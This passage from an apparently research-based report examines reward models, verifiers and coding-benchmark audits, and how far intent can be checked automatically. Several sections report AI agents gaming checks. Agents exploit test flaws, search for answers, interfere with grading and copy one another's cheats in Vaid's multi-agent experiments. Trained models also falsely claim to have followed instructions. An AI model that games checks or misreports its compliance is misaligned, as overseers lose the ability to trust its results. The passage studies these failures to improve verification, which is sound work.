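Benchmarks measure how often a reward model prefers the output that people or an answer key marked as better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use 1,865 prompts, mostly with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. One part tests questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. RM-Bench and JudgeBench use pairs, where guessing scores 50%. *Skill-RM* (2026) compiled these results in June:

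| Reward model | How it judges | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Score only | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| INF-ORM (70 billion) | Score only | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| RRM (32 billion) | Reasons first | 70.1% | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| RM-R1 (32 billion) | Reasons first | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |
| Auto-Rubric (32 billion) | Written rubric | 82.3% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

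*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs scores 96.0% on RM-Bench, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish between good models.

Reasoning in words doesn't give better results overall, and a small model trained on enough good comparisons can outperform much larger ones. Reasoning does help when the answer has to be worked out. On long texts, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that most score-only models got around 70% on mathematical reasoning, while models that generate text exceeded 90%. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) saves time by having the model reason at length only when several quick attempts disagree.

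Learned scores are weak at checking exact instructions. The top Skywork model gets 66.3% on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests them, its worst result. In an example from Liu and Wang, an instruction required the letter "p" at least 15 times, and the two responses had 16 and 13. A trained judge that only read the responses preferred the one with 13 in all six trials. Liu and Wang's own judge ran a one-line program to count the letters and was right every time.

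Reward models are less reliable on agents' work than on chat. *F²DR* (2026) tested them on records of agents doing research on the web, and two older score-only models picked the better record 48.9% and 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. Anyone planning to use a reward model on agents' work should first test it on that kind of work, even if it scores well on chat.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in some uses better than in others. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and how well the model picked the best of 16 responses. When they trained language models using 17 of these reward models, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, but results dropped sharply when the reward model and the model in training came from different families. *UXBench Pro* (2026) adds that such benchmarks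 don't test whether a reward model captures differences between users, which the owner would need to know.

### When a rising score stops tracking quality

A reward model is most accurate on outputs like those it learned from. An agent that searches for high scores will find outputs that the model overrates, a problem called *over-optimisation*. Christiano and colleagues saw an early case when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on forever.

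Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large reward model played the part of the human, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. A language model then wrote *n* responses to each prompt, and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. As *n* grew, the picked response's score kept rising, while its true quality, as judged by the large model, rose at first and then fell. It followed the curve

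$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *R* is the true improvement, *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary output, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the improvement peaks at 1.0 when the system picks from about 150 responses. Picking from 60,000 gives only 0.66. The team fitted the curve on up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

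Part of the explanation is luck. A score is true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score favours outputs whose errors raise their scores. But Gao and colleagues show that simple random error would only slow the improvement, never reverse it. The reward models must therefore have erred in ways that a search could find and exploit, much as models exploit flaws in executable checks.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

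$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K*, which equals *d*², is how far the optimisation may go. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula also shows when to stop: once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation adds risk and no benefit. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this curve fitted far better than growth in proportion to *M* or its square root, though barely better than plain log *M*. Here too a large model stood in for the human, so neither study shows how quickly real people's judgements and scores come apart.

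Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, flattery and made-up reasoning as typical symptoms.

Liu and Wang recently trained a language model against a reward model that compares pairs of responses, the more accurate of the two such models they used for training. The trained model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general chat quality, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but correcting for style removed most of that gain. Its average on IFEval, which tests exact instructions, fell from 77.0 to 73.8, and its average on a harder test of the same kind fell from 51.7 to 39.3. After training, 56 of its 541 IFEval responses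 included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training.

The best protection is to keep asking people to judge drafts. Each month the owner could judge a few of the drafts that the reward model scores highest, because its errors do the most damage there, and add the verdicts to the training data.

### Learned or written standards

Leike and colleagues argue that some intentions may have no precise formal statement, so a system has to learn them. They compare this with recognising cats and dogs, which models learn from labelled pictures although nobody can write down what makes a cat look like a cat. Similarly, the friendliness rubric gave a stiff message full marks and a warm one less, while a person comparing the two would have immediately ranked the warm one higher. Test results partly support the argument. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports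 that a Skywork reward model averaged 90.3% over three benchmarks, against 87.2% for the paper's own rubric method, but the rubric method scored higher on exact instructions, at 81.9% against 64.1%.

The reply is that nobody can inspect or contest a number. If a reminder fails a rubric, the employee can see that the judge objected to the third sentence, and can argue that the judge misread it or that the rule is silly. But if it scores 1.7 against a pass mark of 1.9, the employee can't see what was wrong and so has no specific objection to dispute. The owner also can't tell whether the model has learned to reward warmth or just signatures without running experiments, such as removing the signature and scoring the draft again.

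Reward models that write out their criteria may not answer this objection, because those criteria can drift away from the task. Liu and Wang trained a model to write rubrics, then rewarded it whenever its rubric led a judge to prefer the response that people had preferred. On prompts with exact instructions, the judge's accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 62.1%, while the share of expert-written criteria that the rubrics matched fell from 47.2% to 39.2%. Explicit demands, such as writing entirely in Spanish, were replaced by generic qualities such as accuracy. A readable standard that predicts people's choices may therefore still differ from the standard those people would give.

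A learned score does the least harm when it is used only to decide what the written criteria leave open. Liu and Wang's scoring formula counts the hard rules that a response satisfies and adds a fraction below 1 for its other qualities, so those qualities only break ties between responses that satisfy the same number of rules. The owner could likewise use a reward model to choose among the drafts that pass every compulsory check.

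## Testing the check before trusting it

A database query, a rubric or a reward model can produce clear, repeatable results and still measure the wrong thing, so people should test a verifier before relying on it.

### Running the check on work of known quality

The basic test is to run the verifier on work that people have already judged. The share of good samples it fails estimates its false rejection rate, and the share of bad samples it passes estimates its false acceptance rate. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, used four kinds of sample:

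- a reference solution
- valid variants, which meet the same requirements in a different way
- ordinary errors, such as unfinished work and near misses
- attacks, which try to pass without doing the task

Testing a verifier on one good and one bad sample is enough to detect whether it passes everything or fails everything. Detecting a verifier that accepts only the reference solution also requires a correct solution that differs from the reference.

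Yin and colleagues had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks and ran the verifiers on 4,993 samples that the models hadn't seen. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of the valid work and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid work. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers did best overall, accepting 67% of the valid work and rejecting 95% of the invalid work. The high rejection rates partly reflect verifiers that rejected every sample of their task, good or bad. In detailed records for nine of the models, such verifiers produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections.

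The models could test their verifiers on their own solutions, but this often failed to reveal the problem. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's verifier allowed only listed operations, and the list omitted a harmless look-up that the task permitted. All nine valid samples used the look-up, so the verifier rejected them all. The model's own trial solution didn't use it, and the model submitted the verifier without seeing a correct solution pass. In other cases the trial solutions did pass, but only because they followed the verifier's mistaken rule. Whoever writes a check should therefore get at least one valid sample from somebody else.

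The set of samples needs a test too. If switching off one of the verifier's rules changes no verdict, the samples don't test that rule. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes to the verifiers that came with their tasks, and confirmed that their samples detected every one. During screening, they also removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because the existing verifiers were faulty. In 35 of those, the software counted skipped tests as passed.

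When bad samples are scarce, people can make them by altering good ones. The owner could take a correct round of reminders, damage it in one way at a time, and run the query that checks who received a reminder:

| Alteration | Result of the query |
|---|---|
| Delete one reminder | Fail |
| Send one reminder twice | Fail |
| Redirect one reminder to a customer who owes nothing | Fail |
| Change the amount in one reminder | Pass |
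| Make every message blank | Pass |

The query catches three of the five. It was only meant to check recipients, so the two misses aren't programming errors, but they show that something else has to check the messages. The owner should also try harmless changes that ought to pass, such as sending the reminders in a different order.

### The specification that accepted an empty list

Altered outputs also revealed the flaw in the "common elements" specification, which expert reviewers had rated strong. Its two lines allow only shared elements and forbid repeats:

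$$\forall x:\ x \in \text{result} \Rightarrow (x \in a \,\wedge\, x \in b)$$

$$\forall i < j:\ \text{result}[i] \neq \text{result}[j]$$

The correction replaces ⇒ in the first line with ⇔ ("if and only if"). If list *a* is 1, 2, 3 and list *b* is 2, 3, 4, the right output is 2, 3. The table shows how both versions treat that output and six alterations of it, assuming that the correction keeps the line about repeats:

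| Output | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| (empty) | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 2 | Accepts | Accepts |

The original catches three of the five clearly wrong outputs, and the corrected version catches all five. Both accept 3, 2, which is wrong only if the person cares about order. Lahiri therefore measures completeness as the fraction of altered outputs that a specification rejects, without expecting it to reject all of them. Someone still has to look at each altered output it accepts and decide whether that output was wrong.

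The test needs only inputs and outputs, so it can take place before anyone writes the program. Formulas like these can't always be run as code, so a solver evaluates them on each example. Lahiri's *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) applied the method to roughly 150 specifications, most of them written by GPT-4 and labelled by people. The results agreed closely with the labels, but they exposed three wrong labels and two specifications with copying errors that the reviewers had missed. Lahiri warns that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and models really make.

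Experts could approve the original because both lines are true of every correct result, and a reader who checks only that will find nothing wrong. A second person comparing a criterion with the intent should instead ask what bad work would satisfy it. It also helps if they read the owner's instruction and write down a few results the owner would accept or reject before they see the criterion, which may otherwise lead them to adopt its author's interpretation. If they disagree with the criterion's author about a result, the owner has to decide.

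### Why error rates are not enough

Suppose these tests show that a verifier accepts 95% of correct work and only 5% of wrong work. How far to trust a pass still depends on how often the agent succeeds. Out of 10,000 attempts:

| Attempts that are correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
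| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

With *p* for the share of attempts that are correct, τ for the share of correct work the verifier accepts and *f* for the share of wrong work it accepts, the last column is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

When success is rare, there is so much wrong work that even 5% of it outnumbers the correct work.

Letting the agent retry until something passes doesn't solve this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the chance of getting correct work after up to *N* independent attempts as the fraction above multiplied by the chance that anything passes at all. In the bottom row of the table, the chance of getting correct work is about 1% after one attempt and 11% after twenty, and it never exceeds 16% because five out of six accepted results would be wrong. That limit is still 15 percentage points above the agent's unaided 1%, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025)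 uses this difference to measure what a verifier adds.

Repeated attempts also give wrong results more chances to pass, as happens when a reward model scores the drafts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns that this can fill training data with wrong solutions to the hardest problems.

The most effective remedy is to reduce false acceptance. If 1% of attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts 95% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work, then 16% of the work it accepts is correct. Accepting all correct work would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting false acceptance to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

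### What audits of coding tests have found

Coding benchmarks provide the best evidence on how such checks perform in practice. In a typical task, an agent receives a real bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The agent's patch (its change to the code) succeeds if it passes a fixed set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 such tasks, seemed unusually reliable because three experts had independently reviewed each one.

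OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had asked for. Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct solutions.

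OpenAI also found that, for some tasks, every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text, presumably from training data. A pass could therefore mean that the model remembered the answer. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. The research group Epoch AI had judged the error rate of SWE-bench Verified to be relatively low, but now labels it "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

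OpenAI's first audit looked at tasks that a model had failed, so it was bound to find mostly false rejections. Finding false acceptances requires examining work that passed. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks. For each attempt, an agent listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour. The team refuted 1,545 of the passes, or 34.4%, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

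| Benchmark | Attempts that passed | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

In one refuted attempt, the agent added a feature for replacing parts of a list. The official tests always took the new values from a separate list, but the agent's code went wrong when the values came from the list it was changing.

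The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the refuted attempts. On the other four benchmarks together, the share is 18.6%. A model also made the final judgment on what each description required, and people might read some descriptions more leniently. But each refutation includes a test that anyone can rerun. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon had the highest shares, even though their developers wrote new tests specifically to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones.

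The research organisation METR studied the broader question of whether a project would accept the patches that passed. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's own staff, not the projects' maintainers, reviewed 15 patches. Only four had passed, and none of the four was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The reviewers estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix on average, whereas the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task.

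For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified judged 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also judged 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates of the models' patches by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rates, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The tests rarely rejected good patches. Only one of 27 issues had a failing patch that the maintainers would have merged.

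METR's figure for SWE-bench Verified is far higher than the 7.6% that Yao and colleagues refuted. One reason is that METR's newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol. The two teams also applied different standards. Yao and colleagues needed a failing test for something the description required, while a maintainer in METR's study could reject a patch for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Many of the rejected patches did what the tests were meant to check and fell short in other ways. Human contributors normally get to revise their work, but the agents did not, so some of these patches would probably have been approved after a few comments and revisions.

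### When agents satisfy the check but not the intent

Most of these failures could be honest mistakes that the tests missed. *Reward hacking*, by contrast, means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. An agent may tailor its work to the tests it can see, search for the answer instead of working it out, or interfere with the grading. Reward hacking a written check is analogous to over-optimising a reward model.

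Incorrect work can often pass a check. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a program that searched for weaknesses found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests in 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. In an audit of 13 frontier models on tasks with script-based graders, the rate at which agents exploited such weaknesses ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

Such rates also depend on what researchers count. *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trained a small coding agent, records separately whether an attempt to cheat was *present* and whether it was *effective*, meaning that it could plausibly have changed the score. If an agent weakens a test that the grader later replaces, the attempt is present but not effective. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counted attempts. Nearly every frontier model tried to find the answer, even in an environment that offered no way to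 obtain it, and mostly on the hardest problems. Correct solutions are also rarest on those problems, so a pass on a hard task deserves the most suspicion.

Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

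Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. When agents saw in the team's shared record that a colleague's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of the effect came from learning what the system would accept. Of 68 lone agents who were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions.

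Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no verdicts shown, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

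Warnings from honest colleagues worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

These percentages don't show how common cheating is in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a test that honest work couldn't pass. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while many of the most striking results came from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Still, the experiments show how rejecting correct work can lead to accepting bad work, since the faulty test gave agents a reason to cheat and then passed the cheats. Running a known good solution against the test before the agents started would have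 revealed the fault.

### Defences and their limits

One defence is to hide some checks from the agent. An agent can't tailor its work to a test it has never seen, and a large gap between its results on visible and hidden tests suggests that it has overfitted to the visible ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists such overfitting as a risk of rewarding coding agents for passing tests. In its 2025 study, METR hid the tests and found no solutions tailored to them, but several agents found the original human solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. Hidden checks can also become known over time, as happened when SWE-bench solutions entered training data. Hiding a check also doesn't make it more thorough. SWE-Marathon hides its tests from agents, yet Yao and colleagues refuted more than half of the passes they examined there.

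Another defence is to vary the checks, which works best when someone designs new ones after seeing the work. On three benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared their audit with SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens a task's tests in advance. SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted. A cheaper version of the audit, which examined a few attempts per task and reran the resulting tests on the rest, caught 72.4%. It cost about $1.40 per attempt, compared with about $9 for the full audit. But about half of the attempts that the cheaper version rejected had survived the full audit, often because the task description was unclear. Both versions use a correct reference solution to validate new tests, and someone who delegates a new task usually doesn't have one.

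Judge models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. Repairing known weaknesses helps. In one set of agent tasks, it cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. But a repair may cover only the weaknesses people have already found. When researchers retrained a judge to resist known tricks, a new search found others that still made it accept wrong answers 9% to 31% of the time.

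An unchanged verifier can also become less reliable when the model it checks changes. Gupta and Joshi describe one that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. The owner should repeat the tests on fresh samples of the agent's work whenever the agent switches to a new model.

The remaining defence is for people to audit a random sample of the work that passed. If the owner reads 59 accepted reminders and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted reminders are bad. (If exactly 5% were bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%.) This assumes that the owner notices every fault, and people are not that reliable. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. Sampling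 is also a poor way to rule out rare but serious mistakes, because the owner would have to read about 3,000 accepted reminders without finding a fault to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand is bad.

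## How much of real intent can be checked

The share of intent that a program can check depends on what one counts. Suppose a manager asks for a report that has a title, stays under 2,000 words, includes last month's sales figures and persuades the board to open a new shop. A program can check three of these four requirements, or 75%, but it can't check the whole instruction, so counting by instruction gives 0%. If the three checkable requirements take ten minutes of a two-day job, they make up about 1% of the working time. Checking them would be almost no help in predicting which of several drafts the board would prefer, because nearly every draft would meet them.

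Researchers have measured some of these shares, but on very different kinds of work.

### Written instructions to coding agents

Developers keep standing instructions for coding agents in *context files*, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* examines 621 versions of such files from public GitHub projects. A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, about 24 per file, and labelled whether each met three conditions. An instruction is *explicit* if the file states it directly, *actionable* if it describes something concrete an agent can do, and *observable* if the resulting files show whether the agent complied.

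| Conditions met | All candidates, labelled by the model | Sample checked by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 69.3% | 66.4% |
| Explicit and actionable | 58.6% | 54.2% |
| Explicit, actionable and observable | 44.0% | 27.7% |

The sample contains 2,114 genuine instructions from 84 files. The model's labels mostly matched the person's on what was explicit or actionable, but the model labelled too many instructions as observable. Over 90% of the corrections to the observable label changed a yes to a no. The 27.7% figure is therefore the better estimate, although it rests on one researcher's judgement.

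"Run the linter" meets the first two conditions but not the third. If the linter has nothing to flag, the agent's files are the same whether or not it ran the linter. A verifier could run the linter itself, but that would only show whether the code is clean, not whether the agent followed the instruction. Most developers probably care more about the clean code, so they could reword the instruction as "the linter reports no problems" and lose little. The 27.7% is a limit for verifiers that see only the finished work, and a log of the agent's commands would raise it.

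This limit affects instructions about procedure most. The model classified only 189 of 767 clear instructions about building and running software as observable, compared with 3,279 of 3,738 about the details of the code.

The researchers then tried to turn the 6,552 instructions that the model had labelled observable into scripts. For each one, another small model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented code changes, one that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and a second script agreed with it on most of those. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions, or 62.9%. The rate varied by subject:

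| Subject of the instruction | Share that obtained a script |
|---|---|
| Configuration and environment | 75.6% |
| Architecture | 72.5% |
| Testing | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 61.2% |
| Security | 48.5% |
| Management | 47.7% |

Instructions about architecture and testing were converted into scripts more often than average, although the researchers had worried that scripts would cover only superficial matters such as formatting. A stronger model would probably convert more instructions, since in most failures either no candidate script was accurate enough or no second script agreed with the best one.

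A researcher read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) did what the instruction required. The most common mistake was treating an example as a requirement, such as demanding the exact file name that the instruction gave as an illustration. If that sample is representative, about 2,900 of the 14,902 candidates, or 20%, have a correct script. Some of those scripts may also check things that a person would call unobservable. By the human reviewer's standard, the whole collection should contain only about 4,000 observable instructions, slightly fewer than the number with accepted scripts.

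Only 2,053 scripts could be run on a real change that an agent had made to the right type of file. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. This split is partly due to small samples, since half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. The researchers conclude that checking a few rules gives little assurance about the rest.

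Faulty scripts probably also explain some of the split. A script that requires the file name used in an example will fail almost every change, so agents appear never to follow the instruction. Other scripts are too lenient, and 62.3% of accepted scripts passed a change that touched no relevant files. The researchers excluded changes to the wrong type of file, but a change to an unrelated file of the right type could still count as compliance. They can't tell which error is larger. They also don't know what agents would have done without the instruction, so some compliance may be default behavior.

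All these percentages cover only what the developers wrote down. In the SWE-chat sessions, for example, 56% of first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Context files are also meant for repeated use, so developers may word them more carefully than one-off requests.

### How people choose among texts

One can also start from the choices people make, whether or not they could explain them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* introduces CreativePreferences, a dataset of 2.8 million texts with 317 million votes, decisions and other reactions to them. It has 42 tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Each task is to predict a choice that people really made, such as which paper a conference accepted or which story readers upvoted. The method works like this:

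1. Several search procedures, most of which show a language model examples of the texts and their outcomes, propose properties that might explain the choices.
2. The researchers implement each property both as a program and as a written criterion for a judge model. For a proposed code change, a program might count tests that used to pass and now fail, while a judge might assess whether the description explains what changed and why.
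3. One model learns to predict the choices from the programs' scores alone.
4. Another model learns from the programs' scores and the judge's scores together.
5. A *full model* learns from the texts themselves, with or without those scores, whichever works better.
6. The researchers compare the three on texts that they held back from training.

In this scheme, a preference is *verifiable* to the extent that programs can predict it, and *articulable* to the extent that programs and written criteria together can. Whatever only the full model predicts may be *tacit*, meaning that people share the standard but can't put it into words. The researchers call this remainder an "articulability gap" rather than tacit knowledge because they can't prove that tacit knowledge causes it.

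They measure each prediction by its AUC, the probability that the model scores a random chosen text above a random unchosen one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the formula subtracts it:

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC of programs and criteria} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of full model} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on short stories, programs and criteria reach 0.665 and the full model reaches 0.792. The articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or 57%. Programs alone reach 0.609, and the same calculation gives a verifiable share of 37%. The table applies it to one task from each field:

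| Choice to predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Verifiable share | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on coding answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 61% | 92% |
| Whether an agency responded to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 64% | 88% |
| The BBC's most-read articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 53% | 86% |
| Votes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 52% | 85% |
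| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 40% | 74% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 50% | 58% |
| Votes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 37% | 57% |

In the researchers' summary by field, the articulable share of people's shared preferences is at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Some individual tasks fall outside these ranges, such as votes on mathematics answers. Humour was easier to describe than the researchers expected. Its median articulated share is 85%, and criteria such as misdirection account for much of this, but programs capture only about 30%.

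Across all the fields, programs capture between 13% and 80% of the predictable preference. The share is highest for predicting which mathematics answer earned a "bounty", a reward a user offers for a good answer. It is lowest for predicting which posts moderators removed from four forums for long-form writing and discussion. Programs and criteria together capture only 27% there, but much of that shortfall seems to come from pooling forums with different rules. With both, the AUC is 0.606 for the four forums together and 0.837 for the books forum alone. A low share can therefore mean that the data combines groups with different standards, even if people could state each group's standards.

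The choices of editors and juries were generally easier to articulate than those of crowds. For research papers, the articulated share was 64% for prizes and 58% for citations. When the full model and the criteria-based model disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria-based model. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, it was right only 1.4 times as often.

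### How well the articulability gap holds up

The gap would be misleading if the search had simply missed good criteria. To estimate what it missed, the researchers borrow a method that ecologists use for unseen species. If the last round of searching mostly finds criteria that earlier rounds had already found, few are left. The estimated limit on the missing value is

$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

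where *G* is how much the last round raised the AUC and μ is the share of its proposals that were new. A last round that adds 0.01, with half of its proposals new, leaves at most another 0.01 to find. This assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first. For the short stories, the argument is convincing: going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levels off at 0.668. It is much weaker elsewhere. For the BBC's most-read articles, the gap is 0.045 and the limit is 0.065, so undiscovered criteria could close the gap completely. The same is true of at least three other tasks.

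Better prompts for the judge models could add up to 0.05, and better judges up to 0.031. That wouldn't close the 0.127 gap for stories, but it is as large as many of the smaller gaps. Also, no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. An experienced fiction editor might put into words things that the automatic search never found.

The full model may also be picking up clues that have nothing to do with quality, such as the time of posting or the boilerplate in a press release. The researchers dropped a task about patents after finding that the successful applications had come with an extra document that gave the answer away. For 13 other tasks, they listed such clues and statistically removed their influence from the full model's scores. It then stayed ahead of the written criteria in only three. One was the votes on stories, where its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which would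 raise the articulated share from 57% to about 70%. Another was citations, where the share would rise from 58% to about 82%. (These revised shares are probably too high, because they correct only the full model.)

The researchers reply that correcting for length also removes some of the real quality that readers liked, since longer stories, for example, may also be better. They conclude that the other ten tasks provide no evidence either way. That is fair, but it makes the headline claim of a gap "in every field" less secure than it sounds, because the evidence is strongest for fiction.

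Even when the gap is real, people can sometimes say what the criteria missed. Two people read texts that the full model had rated much higher than the criteria-based model had, and they often named the reason easily: clear writing, a twist in the story, or a new idea. A judge model that reads one text at a time can't tell whether an idea is new. Adding information about how similar texts had fared closed 46% of the gap for citations, but only 12% for stories. Part of the gap that seemed tacit therefore comes from missing context, which a better-informed verifier could use.

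The shares also look higher than they should because their denominator is what the full model can predict, not everything people care about. For conference decisions, the full model's AUC is 0.777, while the average score from half of a paper's reviewers predicts the decision with an AUC of 0.881. Using the reviewers' figure as the benchmark lowers the articulated share from 61% to 44%. This comparison favors the reviewers, because their scores feed into the decision, but it still shows that the full model misses a lot. For predicting which very short stories made an annual best-of list, written criteria beat the full model, so the articulated share exceeds 100% even though the criteria rank only about 60% of pairs correctly.

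More importantly for people who delegate work, the study measures shared preference, not task success. Automatic checks of mathematical correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Correctness can still be checkable and important, because if most of the competing answers are correct, people choose between them on other grounds, such as clarity. Likewise, a paper with few citations may be sound. Acceptance usually requires only that work be good enough, and a standard for that may be much easier to write down than what makes one story more popular than another.

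The word "verifiable" is also broader here than in the rest of the literature on verifiers. One of the best programs for predicting votes on stories measures how the text is divided into paragraphs and how densely it describes action. These measurements help predict what readers will like, but no reader asked for a certain density of verbs, and an agent could easily produce that density in a terrible story.

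### What people ask AI systems for

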